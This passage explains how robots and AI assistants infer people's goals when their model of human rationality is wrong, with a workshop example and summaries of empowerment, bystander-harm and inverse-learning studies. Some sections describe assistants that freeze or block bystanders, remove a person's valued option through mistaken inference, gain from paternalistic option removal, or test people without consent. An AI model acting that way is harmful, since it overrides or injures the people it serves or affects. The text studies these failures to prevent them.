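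For a bystander, the measure has an awkward property. When her action settles the outcome, as it does in the workshop, effective empowerment is just the unpredictability of her choice. The table shows it for women who all have the kiln goal:

| How she chooses | Days at the kiln | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, no discount | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| β = 0.5, discount of 0.8 per step | 32% | 0.90 bits |
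| β = 0.5, no discount | 88% | 0.53 bits |
| β = 1, no discount | 98% | 0.13 bits |
| Always takes the best action | 100% | 0 bits |

Under this measure, the robot has less to protect when a woman is better at getting what she wants. If she uses the kiln every day, the measured loss from blocking it is zero, although she actually loses 4 every day. *Active Inference* describes the same effect from the agent's side: once an agent has preferences, the range of actions it might take shrinks, and so does its empowerment.

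The measure does better when goals change. If the woman needs the kiln on half of her days and the bench on the other half, and always goes to the right one, her effective empowerment is one bit. The measure depends on whether the robot can predict her action from the situation, and varied goals make that harder even when the person is perfectly rational.

The proof that raising effective empowerment helps people also depends on a rationality model. Myers and colleagues assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that she could eventually reach every state. Over long enough horizons, they then show that:

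average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × the square root of effective empowerment

Her guaranteed reward increases with effective empowerment but decreases as β rises. The guarantee doesn't cover someone with a systematic bias. The assistant can therefore be trained without a rationality model, but the theoretical case for training it this way depends on one.

Low empowerment can also be a reason to help. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. A language model judged what was predictable, so it served as the model of the human. In a test with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Programmers are usually happy not to write predictable code, but the woman's visit to the kiln may be the whole reason she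 came, even if it is predictable.

### Bystanders in 400 grid worlds

Yang and colleagues turned effective empowerment into a measure of harm to bystanders. They add up a bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight, first with a reference assistant and then with the trained one. The trained assistant *disempowers* the bystander if her total is lower with it than with the reference assistant. In their experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

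Their theorem concerns *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these than the reference, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. She loses at least 2 bits, so she ends up disempowered unless the assistant's other effects give her at least 2 bits back. The result is close to simple addition, but it shows that harm depends on how often an assistant takes such actions, not just on whether its surroundings allow them.

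To see how often this happens, they generated 400 layouts on 5-by-5 grids, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
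| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there. The 96 percent figure comes from assistants that kept freezing the bystander, probably because her movements got in the user's way.

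These percentages include any loss, however small, and the layouts are not a sample of real places. The generator is designed to start the user in a cramped spot surrounded by boxes. Comparing the columns is more informative, because the same layouts produced very different results under different objectives. The difference was statistically significant only for the two more capable kinds of assistant.

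Calculating effective empowerment involves a rationality model. The definition uses the bystander's own behavior, and the simulated bystander takes the shortest path to her goal. This makes her almost perfectly predictable, so her effective empowerment would be close to zero whatever the assistant did. The published algorithm instead has everyone move at random for three steps. This is equivalent to a Boltzmann model with β = 0, and it makes the measure behave more like potential empowerment.

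A measure that assumes random movement can miss obstacles to distant options. From the workshop door, a woman who takes three random steps might reach the bench but can't reach a kiln five steps away, so a crate in front of the kiln would not affect the measure. It would affect the measure on days when she had already walked most of the way there. The total would therefore give the kiln less weight the less often she used it, the same mistake the robot made when it ignored her impatience.

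Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered her, the change raised her empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Two papers bring goals back without asking which one a person has. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power by how many goals she could reach, and how reliably. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of axioms. A goal here is a set of states that she might want to bring about. Her capability for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the episode has ended without it. Otherwise:

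capability(state, goal) = γ × the average of capability(next state, goal)

This is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced by γ for each step of delay. Her power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

power(state) = log₂ of the sum over goals of capability(state, goal)²

Someone who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The measure squares the probability of reaching each goal, so two goals that she reaches half the time count for less than one that she always reaches. The exponent can be any number above 1, but the 2026 paper argues that 2 is the natural choice.

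The average over next states depends on what she would do in pursuit of each goal, so the robot needs a rationality model for every goal. The 2025 paper uses a mixture:

P(action | goal) = ν × P(action | habit) + (1 − ν) × P(action | Boltzmann choice)

ν is the share of her behavior that comes from habit. In the model, she also expects the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption to give the robot a reason to make clear commitments, not because it is realistic.

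With these formulas, a robot can account for human error. If people give a wrong command 10 percent of the time, the robot may ask for confirmation before acting. In a small grid world, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

In the workshop, however, a better rationality model can make the robot less protective. The calculation here has two possible goals, reaching the kiln and reaching the bench, and no reduction for delay. If the crate blocks one place, she always reaches the other, so her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

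| Assumed behavior | Reaches the kiln if she wants it | Reaches the bench if she wants it | Power with both open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| β = 0.5, no discount | 88% | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| β = 0.5, but stops at the bench from habit on 64% of days | 32% | 96% | 0.02 bits |
| β = 0.5, discount of 0.8 per step | 32% | 89% | −0.17 bits |

The last row, the correct model of the woman, implies that blocking either place would *increase* her power. The model that leaves out her impatience implies that blocking a place would lower her power by 0.63 bits. Leaving out her impatience would keep the robot from taking away the kiln here, although it led the robot to take the kiln away when it inferred her goal. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, the two capabilities in the last row would sum to 1.21, and blocking a place would lower her power.

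Heitzig and Potham present the general effect as an advantage, because the robot won't overwhelm people with choices. When each option serves a different goal and the person is Boltzmann-rational, the best number of options under the squared formula is about exp(β) − 1, which is about 2 for β = 1 and 19 for β = 3. A robot that assumed β = 1 when it was 3 would therefore see a benefit in closing 17 of 19 useful places.

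If β varies from one situation to another, the robot also has an incentive to seek situations where people choose better. In the best case, it labels the doors and gives the woman time to think. But the robot can act only on its estimate of β, so it will also favor situations where that estimate is too high. Both papers warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behavior, which they call "wishful thinking".

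The robot needs a behavior model, but it can't learn one by watching people whose goals are unknown, for the same reasons that it can't identify their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the robot weights the possible goals by its Bayesian beliefs about the person. Their measure would then also have the difficulties of goal-weighted penalties.

### What she could attain and what she will attain

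These measures disagree about whether to count the best a person could do or what she will probably do. For the woman with the kiln goal, the value of an average day is:

| | Both places open | Kiln blocked | Bench blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she will attain | 7.27 | 6 | 10 |
| What she could attain | 10 | 6 | 10 |

A penalty on attained value doesn't penalize the robot for blocking the bench. If the robot is also rewarded for improvements, it gains 2.73 by blocking the bench, which gives it the incentive for paternalism that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI assistants, argues that an AI risks disempowering a person when it replaces her value judgments with its own, however good its intentions.

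Attainable value can never rise when an option disappears, so it gives the robot no such motive. But if the robot is certain that she has the kiln goal, blocking the bench doesn't lower this measure either, so the bench isn't fully protected. The measure helps when the robot is unsure. If each goal has a probability of one half, the robot uses the side room, as the robot that kept its prior did. Under attained value with credit for improvements, blocking the bench gains 2.73 if she has the kiln goal and loses 3.55 if she has the bench goal. The average loss is 0.41, which is less than the loss from using the side room. Blocking the kiln has the same average loss, so the robot would block one or the other.

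There is also a good case for protecting attained value. Suppose the crate blocks the usual way to the kiln but leaves a back entrance that the woman doesn't know about. She could still attain 10, so a robot that protects attainable value sees no harm, but she will go to the bench and get 6. The same problem arises with a door she can't open or a sign she can't read. An option that a person will never find does her little good, and a robot can recognize this only if it has some model of what she knows and how she acts.

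Designers could keep attained value as the measure and penalize any change to it, as Turner and colleagues penalize changes to an agent's own abilities. The penalty would be 2.73 for blocking the bench and 1.27 for blocking the kiln, so the robot would use the side room. But the robot would also be penalized for clearing rubble away from the kiln, since that would change the value she attains.

Protecting the value a person could attain, whatever her goals, can waste effort, as it did when the robot that assumed β = 0 kept the kiln clear for a woman who hardly wanted it. People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that maximizes options might hinder such choices, such as a family's decision to have a child even though they can then travel less freely. An agent that is penalized only for the options it removes itself has no reason to interfere.

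## Hedging across rationality models and detecting a bad fit

A robot that has to rely on a rationality model can still limit the damage from a wrong one. It can hedge across several models, or watch for signs that none of its explanations fits and then become more cautious.

### Mixing models

The simplest hedge is a *mixture*. The robot gives each rationality model a starting probability, applies Bayes' rule to every pairing of a model with a goal, and adds up the results for each goal. Suppose it considers the woman equally likely to discount by 0.8 per step or not to discount at all, with β = 0.5 either way. The ten days then have these likelihoods:

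| | Kiln goal | Bench goal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.8 per step | 0.0022 | 0.00061 |
| No discount | 0.0000002 | 0.00070 |

The four pairings start out equally probable, so the posterior for the kiln goal is the sum of its column divided by the sum of all four numbers. This comes to 0.63, and the robot uses the side room. After a typical month the probability would be 0.97, compared with 0.99 for a robot that knew about her impatience from the start. The designers could give the discounted model a starting probability of only 5 percent, and the robot would still keep the kiln clear after the ten days.

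The mixture's posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors its models would give separately. If every model favors the bench goal, the mixture does too, so mixing undiscounted models with different values of β would not correct the robot here. The designer would have to anticipate impatience and include a model with discounting.

Even with a mixture of models, the robot can't distinguish the impatient kiln user from the careless bench user described earlier. If its second model has no discount and a β of 0.19, the probability of the kiln goal is 0.45 after ten days and settles at 0.5 in the long run. The robot therefore continues indefinitely with the extra work of using the side room for every crate, which is reasonable given what it can infer.

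### Weakening the evidence

Designers who can't name the likely biases can make the robot learn less from what it sees. One method is *tempering*, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1. Like a lower β, it only delays the wrong conclusion. With an undiscounted model at β = 0.5, the power has to be below about 0.24 for the robot to choose the side room after the ten days. A power of 0.2 would typically keep the kiln clear for about two weeks.

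Tempering weakens good evidence just as much. With a power of 0.2, a robot with the correct model would need about nine weeks instead of two before it stopped using the side room.

Another method is to set a floor, a minimum probability for every goal. This makes mistakes easier to undo. After a typical month, the woman would have to use the kiln 11 more times than the bench to bring the undiscounted robot back to even odds, but only three more times with a floor of 1 percent.

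But a floor of 1 percent wouldn't change where the robot puts the crate. Blocking the kiln would mean a loss of 4 for the woman, so the expected loss at that probability is 0.04, far less than the 0.5 for using the side room. The floor would have to be above 12.5 percent, and with only two goals, a floor that high would make the robot always use the side room, whatever it sees. At most seven goals could have such a floor, since the probabilities for eight would add up to more than 1. Floors make more sense for rare but severe losses. If blocking the kiln meant a loss of 100 for her, a floor of 1 percent would be enough to keep the robot from blocking it.

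### Planning for the worst model

A more cautious robot could compute the woman's expected loss under each rationality model and choose the place where the highest of these losses is lowest. The worst-case reward described earlier makes the same kind of comparison across goals instead of models.

| Place for the crate | Loss under the discounted model | Loss under the undiscounted model | Higher of the two |
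|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the kiln | 3.1 | 0.001 | 3.1 |
| In front of the bench | 0.87 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| In the side room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worst-case rule picks the side room, as the mixture does. If the side room is full, however, the rule blocks the kiln, the place she values most. The mixture would block the bench, because its expected losses are 2.5 for the kiln and 1.5 for the bench. The worst-case rule differs because it uses the largest loss in the table, which comes from the undiscounted model's wrong but nearly certain inference.

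The worst-case rule also doesn't learn which model is right. After a typical month, the mixture would give the undiscounted model a probability of less than 2 percent, but a robot following the worst-case rule would still use the side room because of that model. Designers can have the robot discard a model once its likelihood falls below a set fraction of the best model's. If they set that fraction at one twentieth, the robot would typically discard the undiscounted model after about three weeks.

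Hedging across more models makes it harder to find an acceptable action, because almost any action harms someone under some assumption. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe this trade-off in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* for a small drone flying near a walking person. The person's predicted positions can span a wide range, each with some probability, so a drone that accepted no risk might hardly be able to move. They planned for the worst case only for the drone's deviations from its path, which they could limit. For the person's movements, they used probabilities and accepted an estimated collision risk of up to 1 percent.

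Designers who must choose a single model can ask which one does less harm when it is wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions about a person demonstrating a task. A *literal* person just does the task well, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will teach the robot. Suppose a robot is inferring whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises from one half to two thirds, because a literal person would be equally likely to take either route if the grass were allowed. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability rises to 1, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed.

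Milli and Dragan proved that taking a literal person for a pedagogic one is never better than the opposite mistake, as long as the robot and the person share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. For a pedagogic person, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that doesn't.
2. For a robot that expects literal behavior, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't.
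3. For a literal person, a robot that expects literal behavior does at least as well as one that expects teaching.

In data from 60 people, assuming that people were literal worked better than assuming they were pedagogic, even for those whose demonstrations were going to be shown to a learner. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference. Mixtures of rationality models may have the same problem, because a model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily infer their goals better.

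A bystander usually has no reason to teach the robot anything, so the literal assumption fits her behavior. But the proof doesn't cover the workshop, because the robot and the woman don't share a payoff. Only the robot bears the penalty for using the side room.

### Acting only on what the models agree about

Designers could also have the robot act only on conclusions that every plausible model supports. The effect depends on whether the models must agree before the robot protects a place or before it blocks one.

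Suppose the robot protects a place only if the woman's loss if it were blocked is above 0.5 under both models. The robot protects the bench, where the losses are 0.87 and 4.0, but blocks the kiln, where the loss is only 0.001 under the undiscounted model. Now suppose the robot blocks a place only if the loss is below 0.5 under both models. It can block neither place, so it uses the side room. Protecting only what she values under every model is therefore the less protective rule, and adding models weakens it further.

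In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard of agreement based on choices rather than models. As *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) summarizes it, one option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if, roughly, the person never picks the second when the first is available. The standard doesn't require explaining why people choose inconsistently. The ranking may leave many pairs unranked, but it has no cycles, so any finite set of options has at least one that no other option beats.

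Over the ten days, the woman used each place at least once while the other was free, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. A robot that blocks a place only if another place that is still open is unambiguously chosen over it would therefore block neither and put the crate in the side room. If the workshop also had a shelf that she never went to, the robot could put the crate in front of it.

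This standard needs no rationality model, but it handles both random and consistent mistakes badly. A woman with the bench goal, a β of 0.5 and no discount would use the kiln on 12 percent of days, so there is a 72 percent chance that she would use it at least once in ten days. One visit is enough to leave the two places unranked. Over a long period, random mistakes leave almost everything unranked, and the robot can block almost nothing. A woman with the kiln goal who discounts by 0.8 but makes no random mistakes would use the bench every day. The standard would then rank the bench above the kiln and allow the robot to block the kiln.

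Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst set aside choices made in conditions known to mislead people. To decide which choices to set aside, the analyst needs the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### A falling β as a warning

Each hedge depends on the robot's list including the right model or goal. If it doesn't, the robot can use β to detect that all its explanations are poor. When no listed goal explains what a person does, her behavior looks random under all of them, so the best-fitting β is low.

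Fisac and colleagues used this idea for the drone. They call β "model confidence", because a low value may mean the model is missing something even if the person is rational. Their drone kept a probability for each of about ten values of β and updated these as the person walked. When lower values became more likely, the drone predicted a wider range of movements and gave the person more room.

To test this, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and simulated the drone's flight through each recording. They compared the adaptive drone with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10. When people walked straight to a goal on the drones' list, all three performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drones' model, the adaptive drone kept farther away than the other two and also arrived sooner. When people walked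 to a goal that was not on the list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, so the tests did not measure how its caution would affect them.

The drone also gave older observations less weight, so it could recover its confidence when a person became predictable again. Discounting older evidence about the woman's goal in the same way would not stop the robot from blocking the kiln, because at β = 0.5 a single recent bench visit is enough to make it do so even without discounting.

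### Corrections the robot cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the same idea to goals. Their robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm to correct it. Suppose she wants the cup farther from her body, but the robot considers only the cup's distance from the table. If her push also lowers the arm a little, an ordinary learning robot concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table.

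The researchers' robot checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it noticed:

estimated β = k ÷ (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is her push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes it straight down, so the two pushes are nearly equal and β is high. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the arm, so β is low and the robot learns little from it.

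In the first test, 12 people each made single corrections to a feature the researchers had named. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew about that feature. In the second, another 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. When they corrected a feature it didn't know about, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the intended behavior than one that trusted every push. When they corrected a feature it knew about, the two did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β. Estimating β kept the robot from learning something false from corrections to unknown features, but the robot still didn't learn what people wanted from them.

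In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, using a joint posterior over goals and β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every goal, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input. If all the probability is at β = 0, the posterior over goals equals the prior, so the robot with the crate would return to the side room.

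Twelve people guided the robot arm from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficient movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right goal in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, confidence was low for every goal.

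Two further cases went less well. In one, which used a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal on the list. They lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favored lowering it immediately, so a single demonstration could look poorly explained. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's false confidence about the laptop and let it identify the table goal.

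Later systems do more when they detect a bad fit. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that helps a person steer toward goals it recognizes. When none of those goals explains her input, the robot gives back control, watches her finish the task, and adds the new goal to its list.

### A false goal that fits

The laptop case shows the main weakness of this kind of detection. A low β reveals only a poor fit, and a false goal can fit well. Systematic bias can also make a false goal fit well. In the table, the woman has the kiln goal and a β of 0.5, but the robot's model leaves out her discount. After a long record, the robot infers whichever goal and β best fit her behavior under that model.

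| Her discount per step | Days at the bench | Best-fitting goal | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Kiln | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 44% | Kiln | 0.06 |
| 0.88 | 50% | Neither | 0 |
| 0.8 | 68% | Bench | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 80% | Bench | 0.35 |

As her impatience grows, the fitted β falls to zero and then rises again. If the designers set the threshold at 0.1, the robot would raise an alarm at a discount of 0.9, where it infers her goal correctly, but not at 0.8 or 0.6, where it infers the wrong goal. At 0.6, it would mistake her for an ordinary bench user who sometimes strays.

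Choosing a different threshold can't fix this. The robot is fitting one frequency with one adjustable number, so some goal will always fit perfectly. Relatedly, Bobu and colleagues (2020) point out that the more goals a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to explain any given input. Adding rationality models has the same effect, so although it makes a mixture safer, it also makes an alarm less likely. The remedy in both cases is more varied evidence.

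### Learning from changed surroundings

A false goal that fits in one layout may not fit in another. If someone moved the kiln to one step from the door, an undiscounted model could explain the impatient woman's behavior in each layout separately, using the bench goal with a β of 0.19 in the first and the kiln goal with a β of 0.40 in the second. If she spends equal time in both, the best single explanation is the kiln goal with a β of 0.08. The inferred goal is then correct, and the low β suggests that the model is missing something.

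*Active inverse reinforcement learning* lets the observer choose the environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, an expert demonstrates a task in environments that a learner picks from a fixed set. The learner first goes through the set in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then picks the environment where it would learn most about the parts it is still unsure of. After the first phase, the guaranteed limit on its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are in the set.

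In tests with 100 random mazes, a learner that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn and saw 100 demonstrations.

These guarantees assume that the expert follows the learner's rationality model. The paper also considers a misspecified expert, whose behavior in every environment fits a single reward function close to the true one. The error then has a second part, proportional to what the expert loses by acting on the slightly wrong rewards. More demonstrations shrink only the first part. If the expert differs from the model only in how randomly she acts, the second part grows with the square of that difference.

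The woman's impatience violates even this weaker assumption. In the original layout, she acts like someone without a discount who values the bench 1.5 more than the kiln. With the kiln one step from the door, she acts like someone without a discount who values the kiln 3.2 more than the bench. No single reward function explains both, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her. Changing the layout would show the robot that its model is wrong, but the robot would still need a model with a discount to explain why.

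### Testing people who have not agreed to it

The experts in these studies are there to demonstrate a task, and the researchers assume that demonstrations are hard to obtain while changing the environment is easy. But the robot can watch a bystander without burdening her, while changing her surroundings may disrupt what she came to do.

The most informative test can also be bad for the person being tested. In the maze experiments, the learner often picked mazes in which every goal was blocked. With no goal to reach, the expert moved at random, which showed that she valued all the open squares equally. In the workshop, this would mean shutting the woman out of both the bench and the kiln to see where she wandered.

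An option penalty does not reliably limit such tests, because the robot calculates it with the model that the test is meant to check. The undiscounted robot at β = 0.5 estimates her loss from a blocked kiln at 0.001. It would therefore treat an experiment with the kiln as almost harmless, although she would lose the place she values most.

The limit on testing should therefore come from outside the inference. It seems acceptable for a robot to learn from changes that happen anyway, such as another member rearranging the room. When its task leaves it a choice between equally harmless places, it could pick the more informative one. Moving something closer is easier to justify than taking it away, and in the workshop the robot also learns more from it. But moving a kiln can inconvenience other people, and the robot should get her consent before any test that removes an option or puts someone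 at risk. Testing her in secret is a poor substitute for consent, because if she discovers that the room keeps changing to test her, she may start acting for the robot's benefit, and the literal model would no longer describe her.

### When asking is better

Often the robot could just ask the woman whether she would mind a crate in front of the kiln, but asking helps only if her answer can change what the robot does. Suppose people answer such questions correctly 90 percent of the time. After the ten days, the undiscounted robot at β = 0.5 has odds of 2,981 to 1 for the bench goal. If she says that she needs the kiln, the odds fall only to 331 to 1, and the robot blocks the kiln anyway. If the robot had first reset its odds to even, her answer would raise the probability of the kiln goal to 0.9, and the robot would leave the kiln clear.

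Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do something similar with a robot arm. People who demonstrate a task attend to some parts of it and neglect others. Given a diagnosis of which parts a person neglected, the method discards what her demonstrations implied about those parts and keeps the rest. The robot then asks her to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected parts, and it can tell her which part it is unsure about.

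In simulations, discarding the misleading evidence improved the robot's score by an average of 13 percent after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept it. In a study with 12 people, discarding the evidence and explaining the questions each improved the result, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the participants were told what to want, and the robot was given the correct diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis would make it discard good evidence or keep bad evidence, and the workshop robot has no diagnosis unless something indicates that its model may be wrong.

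When explanations in the simulations directed attention to a single neglected feature, the robot's score rose at first and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. The workshop robot should therefore ask the woman which of the two places she would rather keep, instead of asking only about the kiln.

Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on the robot's alternatives. At even odds, a perfectly reliable answer saves the robot 0.5 if the side room is free, and saves the woman an expected loss of 2 if it is full. Asking is most valuable when there is no harmless place for the crate and when the answer will also settle where later crates go. It is least practical when the woman is away or hundreds of people use the room, and the robot then has to choose without an answer.
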